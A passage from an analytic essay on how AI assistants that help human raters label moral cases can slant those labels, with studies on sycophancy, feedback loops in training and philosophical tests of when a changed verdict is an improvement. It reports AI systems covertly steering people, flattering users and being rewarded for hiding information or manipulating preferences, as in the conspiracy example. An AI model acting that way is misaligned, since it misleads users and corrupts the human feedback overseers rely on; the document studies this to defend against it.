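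Noticing a supplier's slant may not help raters much. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after the researchers warned them about the bias.

### How a slant arises without intent

The persuasive chatbot's instructions show how little it takes to slant a conversation. To make an act seem worse, the chatbot had to raise points such as foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences, the duties of a role and alternatives the person had neglected. To make it seem less bad, it had to raise the person's motives, the pressure they were under, what they didn't know and how the harm could be repaired. It had to rely mainly on questions and comparisons, and never reveal which way it was pushing or ask anyone to change a rating.

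Every item on both lists is fair to mention. But a model could draw more often on one list even if nobody told it to persuade anyone, perhaps because earlier raters preferred such answers. Its slant would then come from which facts it included and left out. Order and wording can add to the slant without introducing any error a fact-checker could find. In the kidney case, a summary could say that patient B "has endured seven years of dialysis" or "has managed on dialysis for seven years", and could end with either B's wait or A's three children.

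The considerations a chatbot raises probably affect people's choices more than a friendly tone does. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had a model record which considerations each chatbot raised in about 10,000 conversations with people, and how much it flattered and agreed with the user. The share of considerations on the user's side was the best predictor of how the conversations affected choices, and flattery was the worst.

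That study concerns a slant with no fixed direction. Chatbots tend to side with whoever is using them, which researchers call sycophancy. A sycophantic supplier would give each rater more reasons for the answer they had already chosen.

### Flattering chatbots and people's own conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's verdict on every post was that the writer had behaved badly, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

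The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people only imagined themselves in a conflict.

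Omission may partly explain this, since the endorsing responses were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Yet participants often described the chatbots that sided with them as objective, fair or honest. A rater might therefore call a supplier balanced when it has only repeated the rater's own view.

Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot because they found that people often took neutral responses as approval. Their results therefore compare two opposed suppliers. The source gap is half of the 1.04-point difference between them, or about 0.5 points. The disapproving chatbot might have caused much of that difference by making people doubt themselves.

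In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did compare a flattering chatbot with a neutral one, designed to present several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. In a separate three-week study with 1,364 people, those who had the flattering chatbot were no less intellectually humble than those who had the neutral one, but they were less satisfied with their dealings with other people. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other, but together they suggest that flattery distorts judgment less than the comparison with a disapproving chatbot implies.

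Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,510 Americans to make ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning. They then decided without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one told to make them feel confident in their leaning. About 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the person's leaning, but talking to it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had predicted the opposite.

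With the more flattering chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the person's leaning, and the two sides did not move significantly closer together or further apart. The flattery cancelled an effect that probably came from considerations that didn't support the person's leaning, some of which people hadn't thought of. Regression to the mean can't explain the result, because people in the comparison group also stated a leaning before they decided. The pattern was similar in moral and non-moral decisions, but the moral ones were mostly about money or policy, and people may defend themselves harder in a quarrel with a friend.

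Most raters judge other people's cases, so the third study is probably the better guide to how sycophancy would affect labels. On that evidence, an ordinary chatbot given the rater's first verdict would weaken that verdict less than a balanced chatbot would, but would rarely strengthen it.

If two suppliers with opposed views flatter raters equally, both leave raters closer to their first verdicts and the source gap is zero, so comparing the suppliers wouldn't reveal this problem. Researchers would have to separately track people who started on each side, as Conlon and Schwardmann did.

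### When the supplier is also the model in training

A developer might well use its own model to help the raters whose labels will train that model. The labels could then carry any slant in that help back into the model. The example below uses invented figures and is much simpler than real training.

Let r be the percentage of cases in which raters would call an act wrong without help, and m the percentage in which the model would. The gap between them is g = m − r. Help moves the raters' verdicts a fraction a of the way towards the model, and a smaller fraction b stays with them afterwards:

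labels = r + a × g

raters' view afterwards = r + b × g

The developer trains the model until it matches the labels, so the model's new view is r + a × g. The new gap is the difference between the two:

new gap = (a − b) × g

Suppose that r is 50, m is 70, a is 0.3 and b is 0.2.

| Round | Raters' view at the start | Model's view at the start | Gap | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 70 | 20 | 56 |
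| 2 | 54 | 56 | 2 | 54.6 |
| 3 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 0.2 | 54.5 |

Each round's gap is a tenth of the one before. Adding up what the raters keep from every round gives their total drift:

total drift = b × g / (1 − a + b) = 0.2 × 20 / 0.9 = 4.4 points

The model's views move most of the way toward the raters' views, as the developer intended. But the raters' views also shift, almost entirely in the first round, when the gap is largest. By round 3, the model and the raters agree almost perfectly, so a developer who measured only agreement would consider the training a success, even though neither held the shared view at the start.

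If the developer hires fresh raters for every round, none of them carries anything over from earlier rounds, so b is 0. The raters' view stays at 50, and the model's moves from 70 to 56, then 51.8, then 50.5. Fresh raters remove the drift, but the first round of labels is still six points too high, and a developer who stops after that round keeps the error.

The result is worse if something pulls the model back to 70 before each round. This could happen if the developer starts every new version from the same base model, or later trains it on written principles that restore the old slant. Any movement by the model toward the raters is then undone. Returning raters go from 50 to 54, 57.2 and 59.8, reach about 68 after ten rounds and eventually reach 70. With fresh raters, the labels would be 56 in every round, so the error would stay the same.

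The experiment by Lyu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how b might compare with a. Between 59% and 74% of the difference between its two groups remained after two weeks, and in the illustration b is 67% of a. But the chatbots in that experiment had instructions to argue for one kind of principle, and ordinary help may have a smaller lasting effect.

There is better evidence that *a* can be large. When Schroeder and colleagues showed annotators GPT-4's suggestions for 200 conversation excerpts, the theme that people had based vaccine decisions on data went from 4 appearances to 19. A social scientist using those labels would have concluded that a rare motive was common. The annotators were also more confident in their answers than those who worked without suggestions. In the illustration, a developer who tested the original model against the assisted labels would find a gap of 14 points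 when the real one is 20. The same effect inflated the scores in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, offer a more formal model of people and an AI learning from each other. Everyone is trying to estimate the same unknown number. People make their own noisy measurements and also listen to the AI, which forms its view from what they tell it. They treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own evidence twice when it comes back to them. If N − 1 people give the AI's view a weight of λ₂, and the AI gives each person's view a weight of λ₁, false beliefs become permanent when:

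(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. Below the threshold, everyone eventually finds the right number. The simpler illustration has no such threshold because its raters never become more confident. They always move by a fixed share of the gap, so the gap always closes.

The formal result doesn't carry over directly to moral judgment, which has no agreed number to measure, but the problem of double counting still applies. Raters may take a model's agreement as support for their view when the model learned that view from people like them. The evidence that this already happens on a large scale is mixed. Qiu and colleagues found sudden, lasting drops in the variety of ideas in people's messages to ChatGPT after some new versions came out, but in some cases variety increased over time.

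New raters may also be less independent than they look. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that collecting new human data can't restore a baseline free of AI if people already consult chatbots about their decisions. They admit that nobody knows how common such delegation is. In the illustration, a new rater might arrive with a view of 52 because of chatbot conversations at home, and the developer would record it as the view of someone the model had never influenced.

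### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The easiest safeguard is to record every rater's first verdict before showing them any help. The developer can then test the model against first verdicts, which avoids some of the inflation that Schroeder and colleagues found, and can return to them if the help turns out to be slanted. But recording first verdicts doesn't stop the help from steering raters. If the same raters return every round, their first verdicts in later rounds will already include any drift caused by earlier help, so the developer should compare them with those of new raters.

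The model supplying facts and arguments shouldn't see the rater's first verdict, because a sycophantic model could use it to side with the rater. But hiding the verdict makes it harder to offer arguments against the rater's view. A developer can solve this by having models write arguments for both sides in advance and using separate software to pick the one that opposes the rater's verdict. Every rater shown a given argument would then read the same text.

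In the second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, adding a second supplier with opposed views exposed the slant on U. The experiment didn't test whether a second supplier would also remove a slant, because no one could talk to both chatbots. The two influences might have cancelled out, or the more recent one might have outweighed the other. Using a supplier from outside the training process would weaken the feedback loop, but an outside model may have learned the same slant from similar data.

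Telling raters that the help comes from AI seems to do little to reduce its influence. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, half the participants believed a person had written the response and half believed an AI had. Those who believed it was an AI trusted the source less, but its endorsement affected them just as much.

Raters' opinions of a supplier are a poor guide too. In all three of those experiments, people rated the endorsing responses higher for quality. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, 55% chose to continue with the flattering one, often because they felt it understood them. The preference has limits, since Conlon and Schwardmann found that people enjoyed the most flattering chatbot less than the ordinary one. But a developer who keeps whichever supplier raters like best could easily end up with a sycophantic one.

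Developers could also have people on both sides of an issue check the AI's facts and arguments before raters see them. The best-known model for this is deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin proposed in the late 1980s. An advisory group that includes people with opposing views first reviews a briefing for accuracy and balance. Organizers survey a random sample of the public, then bring the participants together, often for a weekend. Participants read the briefing, discuss it in moderated small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and then answer the survey again.

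At one such event in 2019, called America in One Room, more than 500 registered voters discussed immigration, health care and three other subjects. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals, compared with a control group that answered the same questions without attending. This is encouraging, because one fear is that giving people both sides only hardens their views. But participants also met each other, talked for hours and heard from experts, so we can't tell how much the vetted briefing contributed. None of the chatbot experiments described here used a vetted briefing.

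For the kidney case, a developer could have a model draft one page on dialysis, waiting times and dependents. Two reviewers, one who thinks dependents should count and one who thinks they shouldn't, would each mark false or loaded statements and add missing facts, with a limit of, say, three each. If they couldn't agree on a sentence, the developer would include both versions and label who wrote each. The developer would also leave out any recommendation between the patients, to limit over-reliance.

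This would be too slow for thousands of separate cases, but one page could serve every case about kidneys. A fixed page can't answer a rater's questions, though, and a chatbot that answers them could again introduce a slant in conversation. The choice of reviewers also matters, because two people who disagree about dependents might both assume that age is irrelevant and not notice that the page never mentions it. Before using the page, the developer could ask a few dozen unassisted raters what they would want to know about the patients, and check whether the page covers it.

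## When a changed verdict is an improvement and when it is steering

Even a page of facts that people on both sides have vetted can change raters' verdicts, and the developer then has to decide whether the new verdicts are better. Measuring the change doesn't answer this, because a rater can move a long way for good reasons or a short way for bad ones. A developer could ask whether the change meets six tests:

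1. The information is true, and the rater sees it as relevant.
2. The change appears whichever supplier gives the help.
3. It survives hearing the other side.
4. It lasts, and the rater endorses it later.
5. It would survive learning how the supplier chose the help.
6. It makes the rater's verdicts more coherent.

A verdict that a supplier has steered can pass any of these, and most of them can also reject a real improvement.

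### True facts that the rater finds relevant

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that if information people recognize as relevant changes their judgments, everyone should agree that the informed judgments are better, or at least closer to those people's real values.

This test rules out lies and details that raters would reject as irrelevant, such as an attractive photograph of patient B. But it doesn't stop the supplier from choosing which relevant facts to mention. A rater in the kidney case could accept as relevant both the dialysis figure, which favors patient B, and the facts about foster care, which favor patient A. Her verdict would pass the test whichever of them the supplier mentioned.

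Deciding what is relevant can also require a moral judgment. Suppose a rater learns that B has a conviction for assault and switches from B to A. People disagree about whether a criminal record should count, so a developer who calls this an improvement has taken a side. It is easier to find out whether the rater considers the fact relevant, but a skilled persuader can make many facts seem to matter. Researchers can limit the persuader's influence by asking raters which kinds of facts should count before revealing the facts. A rater who has said that criminal records are irrelevant would then at least notice that she was about to use one.

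### Other suppliers and the other side

If raters change their verdicts in the same direction with two opposed suppliers, the change doesn't depend on which one the developer chose. This matters because if a supplier could have talked a rater into either verdict, the change shows little beyond the supplier's skill at persuasion. But dependence on a source isn't always a defect. A person might have held different views about charity if she had grown up in another religion, and that alone doesn't discredit the views she has.

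Opposed suppliers can also share a mistake. In the 1950s, one supplier might have argued that the state should punish homosexuality and another that doctors should treat it. Both would have led their readers to think that something was wrong with gay people, and the shift shared by both groups of readers would have looked like the effect of good information.

A real improvement can fail the same test if only one supplier has noticed something important. If A's three dependents are adults with jobs, and only the supplier who favors B mentions it, raters will move towards B with that supplier and not with the other. The large difference between suppliers would suggest steering, although the raters who moved were better informed.

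Letting raters hear both sides deals with that case, since the supplier who favors A would have to answer the point about the adult children. It works less well when one side is dishonest. A rater who learns that a factory owner hid evidence of a cancer risk might judge the owner harshly, then soften after the owner's lawyer says the science was uncertain. If the lawyer invented the uncertainty, the rater's earlier verdict was the better one.

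A steered verdict can also survive because the supplier turned the rater against the reply in advance. "You will hear about foster care from people who think childless patients matter less" describes the other side unfairly, and a rater who reads it may dismiss a good argument about foster care. Researchers should therefore collect each side's case separately and vary which comes first. Averaging over the two orders removes the effect of order from the overall percentage, but not from any one rater's label.

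### Later endorsement and disclosure

Asking raters weeks later whether they still accept a change lets them judge it by their own standards, but by then the help has already changed the person answering. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and the easiest way to do that is to soothe her worries about her health. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified at the start. Her later approval can't justify the assistant's influence because it is a result of that influence.

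People may come to endorse a verdict just because they gave it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people valued an option more after choosing it, most often when their original preference was weak or uncertain. A rater who hesitantly changed her verdict might therefore feel surer of the new one a month later, even if the argument that persuaded her was poor. The effects of the slanted chatbots that Lyu and colleagues tested also lasted at least two weeks.

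Researchers can test how strongly raters' later endorsement supports a changed verdict by giving some raters AI-supplied arguments for verdict A and others arguments for verdict B. If 80% of the raters who moved to A still endorse the change a month later, and so do 80% of those who moved to B, endorsement gives no reason to prefer either verdict. A changed verdict that doesn't last isn't necessarily worse, since the rater may have forgotten the fact behind it.

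Telling raters how the facts were chosen is a better test of selection. Suppose a developer tried 40 true facts on earlier raters and kept the three that moved the most people towards B. A rater who learns this would probably, and rightly, want to see the other 37. The developer should actually tell her rather than ask her to imagine being told, because the trolley experiments with ChatGPT suggest that people misjudge how much advice has affected them.

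Some influence persists after disclosure because people can't undo it, as the experiment with biased writing assistants suggests. Disclosure can also make people reject good information. The average survival time on dialysis is the same whether a hospital or a campaign group quotes it. A rater who learns that a campaign group chose the figure should ask what the group left out, but has no reason to stop believing the figure. A developer can disclose a model's instructions and training, but may not know why the model mentioned one fact and omitted another. The most useful disclosure would therefore come with the omitted material and a chance to judge the case again.

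### Coherence and reflective equilibrium

A rater's verdicts are more coherent if they fit with one another and with the principles she accepts. The philosopher John Rawls gave coherence a central place in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He started from considered judgments, which people make calmly and confidently, and set aside judgments they make when they are frightened or stand to gain. A person then looks for principles that fit her considered judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, she may revise either one, and she continues until her principles and judgments agree. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

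A rater can resolve a conflict between a verdict and a principle by revising either one, so coherence doesn't determine where she ends up. Suppose she learns from a model that her verdict against killing the healthy patient in the Transplant dilemma conflicts with her principle of saving the most lives. She could add an exception to the principle or accept the killing. Either would make her views more coherent, but most people would say that accepting the killing means giving up a sound intuition to keep a theory simple.

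The model can influence which she chooses by treating one belief as settled. It can start with the claim that five lives matter more than one, which she agrees with, and ask why she makes an exception. Or it can start with the claim that nobody may treat a person as a supply of organs, which she also agrees with, and ask whether her principle about the number of lives is too simple. Every statement in both conversations could be true and relevant.

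A rater can also easily be consistent without good judgment, for example by always giving the kidney to the richer patient. Coherence is more informative when researchers record which belief a rater gave up, how firmly she had held it, and whether she still thinks it had some force. If she rejected the killing every time a researcher asked over several weeks, a single conversation with a model is weak grounds for recording that she now accepts it.

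### Would full information settle the matter?

Several of these failures occur because the rater has seen only part of the relevant material. One possible standard is that the right verdict is the one she would give if she had seen all of it. Philosophers have examined this idea most closely in theories of well-being. On a full-information theory, what is good for you depends on what you would want if you knew all the relevant facts about your options. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) lists Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt and Rawls among the philosophers who developed or endorsed such accounts.

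Brandt proposed testing whether a desire is rational by a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, though it isn't a treatment for illness. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right times, and considers what logic can show. Desires that survive this are rational. A dislike of dogs that began with one childhood bite is irrational if the procedure would make it fade.

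*Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objects that this confuses conditioning with deliberation. Repetition may weaken a desire by changing a person's associations without giving them any reason to abandon it. The procedure would then separate psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones. The objection also applies to raters, since showing them the dialysis figure ten times might change more verdicts than showing it once, without giving them any new reason to change.

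Other critics argue that "full information" doesn't pick out a single result. David Velleman, writing about Brandt in 1988, pointed out that the same facts can have different effects depending on how someone represents them. A table of survival rates and a patient's diary might both convey what seven years of dialysis involve, yet move a reader to different degrees. Requiring the most vivid version doesn't settle which one to use, since a diary by A's daughter could be just as vivid.

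The order in which a person learns things also matters. Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that such accounts are unworkable, and uses a first kiss as one example. To compare all your possible first kisses, you would have to experience each one as someone who had never kissed anybody, which is impossible after the first. Similarly, a rater can hear only one side of an argument without having already heard the other.

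Connie Rosati (1995) argued that people need some character and outlook to respond to facts at all, and that learning what very different lives are like could change both. It is then unclear why the original person should accept the verdict of the person who results. Don Loeb published a related critique the same year. Sobel says all four critics thought full information was meant to provide a perfect forecast of every option, and couldn't see how anyone could have one.

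### Replies, and the choice of procedure

Defenders can ask for less than full information. In his account of reasons for action, Bernard Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis required accurate powers of imagination. Sobel suggests they asked for no more because a person can understand what an option would be like without knowing every truth. By that standard, a rater might judge the kidney case well after learning a dozen facts and hearing from patients.

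Another reply is to vary the presentation and look for agreement. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest predicting what people would say if they saw a case in more than one order or wording. If raters choose B whether they read the table or the diary, nobody has to decide which one presents the facts properly. Even when well-informed versions of a rater would disagree about A and B, they may all reject selling the kidney to the highest bidder, and that agreement still has some value.

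A harder problem is deciding who chooses the procedure. Facts alone don't settle how much weight a rater should give to vivid stories, or whether she should judge calmly or while moved by a patient's suffering. The developer could follow the rater's wishes about how to receive help, but she may want to hear only from people who already agree with her. It could instead follow the wishes she would have after good help, but then it needs to know what good help is, which is the original question. Her approval of the process isn't enough either, because one-sided material that convinces her may also convince her that she needed that material.

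This makes it hard to treat any imagined version of a rater as the final authority. Several improved versions can still serve as advisers, whose agreement carries some weight and whose disagreement is a warning. Someone has to decide how much to defer to them, and a developer who turns verdicts into labels makes part of that decision for the rater.

### What "improvement" means to a realist, a subjectivist and a constructivist

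David Enoch, to whom Sobel replies, compares improving someone's conditions with maintaining a watch. Changing the battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch would be correct even with a flat battery. Enoch argues that philosophers who think our desires make things good have no comparable reason to prefer informed desires to actual ones.

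The watch comparison suits moral realists, who believe that some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. For them, help improves a verdict if it makes the verdict more likely to be true, and the six tests are ways of checking whether it does. But they have no independent way to confirm that a verdict is true.

Subjectivists believe that what is valuable relative to a person depends on that person's own attitudes. Sobel answers Enoch on their behalf by arguing that an uninformed desire is, in a sense, a desire for something that doesn't exist. If I want a job because I wrongly imagine what it involves, I want the job I imagine rather than the real one. Correcting my desire with information doesn't require assuming that some jobs are good whatever people want.

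Sobel's analogy is a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers let the taster clear their palate between flavors, make sure they are equally hungry each time and vary the order. They can do this without knowing which flavor the taster will prefer, and can even keep the flavors secret from themselves. A developer could copy that last precaution by fixing the facts, arguments and layout before seeing which way they shift verdicts, so that nobody adjusts them until they produce the expected answer.

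The analogy is limited because Sobel defends idealization only for well-being and accepts that an example about taste lends little support to a subjectivist view of other values. The analogy also assumes that the person has a favorite flavor to discover. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg make a similar assumption when they compare a person's corrected moral judgments to a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, which a slip of the tongue can hide. But Kanwal and Tran cite decades of research suggesting that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. A rater who has never thought about kidney allocation may have no settled view to uncover, in which case the help partly creates one.

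Constructivists about ethics hold that moral truths exist only as the results of a suitable reasoning procedure. (Kanwal and Tran also call their approach constructivist, but they mean the psychological claim that people form preferences through interaction.) For ethical constructivists, a verdict improves when the rater reaches it by following the procedure properly. Hearing objections and knowing how a supplier chose the help could then be part of what makes the verdict correct, whereas a realist treats them as signs of reliability. Constructivists disagree about what the procedure requires. Some require little more than consistency with a person's other values, and others require principles that everyone affected could accept.

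These views can disagree about a single label. Suppose a supplier uses true but one-sided facts to move a rater from A to B, and B happens to be the right choice. A realist can say the label has improved, though the process that produced it is unreliable. A subjectivist would want to know whether the rater would still choose B after seeing the rest of the facts. A constructivist might say the verdict has no standing until the rater has gone through a better process. In practice, all three have reason to show the rater the missing facts.

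A realist and a subjectivist would disagree again if two raters received the same full material and moved in opposite directions. The realist would conclude that at least one rater is mistaken. The subjectivist could accept that both verdicts improved, since each may now fit that rater's values better. On that view, a developer who averages the two labels is compromising between people and needs a reason other than accuracy.

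### When AI changes the preferences that judge it

Philosophers can leave these disagreements open, but a developer who trains a model has to settle on some judgment to train it by. Carroll and colleagues show how much depends on that choice. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward for what it does in each state of the world, and the rule for assigning rewards stays the same. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action, a, can change both the state of the world, s, and the person. The chance of each outcome is:

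T(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

The reward also depends on θ, so the same person may reward an action today and punish it tomorrow. A developer has to decide which θ to use for scoring.

In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. At first he wants never to see them, and he scores the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. If Bob's current self does the scoring at every step, the running total is −100, then 0, then +100, so converting him is the best policy for any system that plans more than two steps ahead. If his original self does the scoring, the best policy is to leave him alone.

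Most readers will side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe influence that seems desirable if the story changes, for example to a person who hates the first week of a course and is grateful from then on. Statistics alone may therefore not be enough to identify steering, because the pattern of verdicts before and after help could be identical whether the help educated the raters or manipulated them.

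Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing who scores an AI system's behavior, and find flaws in all of them. The table pairs five of these rules with the nearest choice of label. The match is loose because a rater's label may concern a kidney patient rather than an AI system's behavior.

| Whose judgment counts | Nearest label | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person at the start | First verdict | Can lock in early views and block legitimate changes of mind |
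| The person at the end | Assisted verdict | Rewards any influence that ends in approval |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | Second verdict of an unassisted comparison group | Gives up any improvement the AI could bring |
| One privileged version of the person | Verdict of an ideal observer | Someone has to choose the version |
| Every version the person could become | A change that all versions accept | May rule out every change |

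Standard training on human feedback resembles the second row, because raters judge an answer after reading it. Carroll and colleagues note that such training can reward a language model for flattering raters, sounding authoritative or hiding information. A developer would create the same incentive by rewarding a supplier whenever raters come to agree with it. Rewarding the supplier for accuracy and for covering what both sides consider relevant would be safer.

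Judging a change by the person's original preferences doesn't remove the problem. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, unhappy. Collecting new preferences from time to time may not help either, because a person the system has already changed may ask for more of the same.

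The last row is their own proposal. They call a system's behavior unambiguously desirable if, for every θ the person could reach:

expected score with the system ≥ expected score if the system did nothing

For a rater, this could mean that she wants the dialysis facts before she reads them, is glad afterwards that she read them, and would also have been glad if she had heard the case for A first. A simple factual correction might pass, but a strong argument about whether dependents should count probably wouldn't, because someone whose mind it might change could object to it beforehand. In the Bob example, doing nothing is the only option that passes.

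Later papers extend the worry from single users to whole populations. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that if a system shapes people's preferences, satisfying those preferences shapes people rather than serving them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes "preference laundering", in which a system's objectives become the user's preferences through long interaction and then seem to be the user's own. Something similar would happen if a supplier's slant entered the labels and the developer described those labels as human values.

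But freezing people's preferences also has drawbacks. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that systems which closely follow users' past preferences will fit worse and worse as values and circumstances change. Kanwal and Tran therefore want developers to regulate AI's influence on how preferences develop. They say this development should be coherent, grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation and something people endorse on reflection. These aims overlap with several of the six tests, so measuring them will involve the same hard cases.

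### Which verdict to record

When the tests disagree, a developer still has to decide what to put in the training data. *Moral Change or Noise?* lists the options when a person's moral preferences change: use the earlier preference, the later one, both, their average, or neither. Which to use depends on whether the change was arbitrary or reflects new values, and people's choices alone don't show which it was.

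The invented figures below show how much a supplier's emphasis can affect verdicts. Raters choose between kidney patients A and B, then get help from a supplier who emphasizes either waiting time, which favors B, or dependents, which favors A. A comparison group's verdicts don't change. The last column gives B's score minus A's under the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Label | Share choosing B | B's score minus A's |
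|---|---|---|
| First verdict | 40% | −0.41 |
| Assisted verdict, waiting-time supplier | 55% | +0.20 |
| Assisted verdict, dependents supplier | 30% | −0.85 |
| Average of the two suppliers | 42.5% | −0.30 |

Using the raters' first verdict as the label excludes both suppliers' influence, but it also discards everything the raters learned. Whoever writes the question still influences the first verdict. Kanwal and Tran point to experiments in which people favored a medical treatment when they read its survival rates, but not when they read the equivalent death rates. First verdicts can also go out of date. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, models trained on people's choices became less accurate over time for participants whose answers and apparent reasoning were both unstable.

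An assisted verdict can correct real mistakes, but a developer who trains on it may be training on the supplier's view. In this example, hiring a different supplier would reverse the majority.

Keeping both verdicts loses no information, but most training methods will need them combined. Using only the labels that didn't change discards the raters who learned something important, along with those whom the supplier steered. It can also produce a result that matches neither set of verdicts. Suppose that of 100 raters with the waiting-time supplier, 20 move from A to B, 5 move from B to A, 40 stay with A and 35 stay with B. B's share of the unchanged labels is 47%, compared with 40% of the first verdicts and 55% of the assisted ones. Averaging each rater's two verdicts keeps everyone, but it gives the assisted verdict half the weight whether the change corrected a mistake or resulted from manipulation.

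Recording the spread across suppliers, from 30% to 55%, shows that the majority verdict depends on which supplier helps the raters. The average alone doesn't show this, since a reward model trained on the pooled labels would give A and B equal scores whether half the raters choose B with each supplier or 20% do with one and 80% with the other.

Measuring a spread costs more because each supplier needs its own group of raters, and if the groups are small, a narrow spread may be due to chance. The width also depends on which suppliers are included. Adding one who thinks the rich should go first could make almost any question look unsettled, and using two who share a bias could make a doubtful answer look secure. A standard reward model also can't learn directly from a spread. The developer would have to train the AI model to treat cases with a wide spread as contested, perhaps by explaining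 the considerations on both sides without choosing a patient.

Letting raters say that a case is close also helps. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's kidney website let people choose a coin flip, which shows when they see no significant difference between two patients. If help moves a rater from patient A to the coin flip, it has weakened her preference. Without the coin option, she might have picked patient B, and the change would have looked like a complete reversal.

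No single choice of label suits every conflict between the tests, but the reason a rater changed her verdict can narrow the options. If her first verdict rested on a factual error, it is a weak objection to the new verdict that it didn't last. For example, if she chose A because she thought people usually live for decades on dialysis, her assisted verdict is better supported, even if she later forgets the correct figure and goes back to A.

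If the change depends on the supplier, the developer should look at raters who saw both sides. If those raters also move to B, a one-sided supplier may have left out something important, and the verdict of the raters who saw both sides is the best candidate for the label. If the developer has no such group, or its members split by which side they heard last, the first verdict and the spread are more honest records than either supplier's result. The case for keeping first verdicts is even stronger when the supplier is the model in training, since assisted labels could train the model on its own slant.

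A verdict that a rater changes to make her views consistent needs different treatment. A rater who comes to accept killing one patient to save five may have reasoned well, but the developer can keep a record of her earlier judgment and test it again in other cases. If she still refuses to let a surgeon take a healthy visitor's organs, her new label probably reflects that one argument more than her beliefs about killing.
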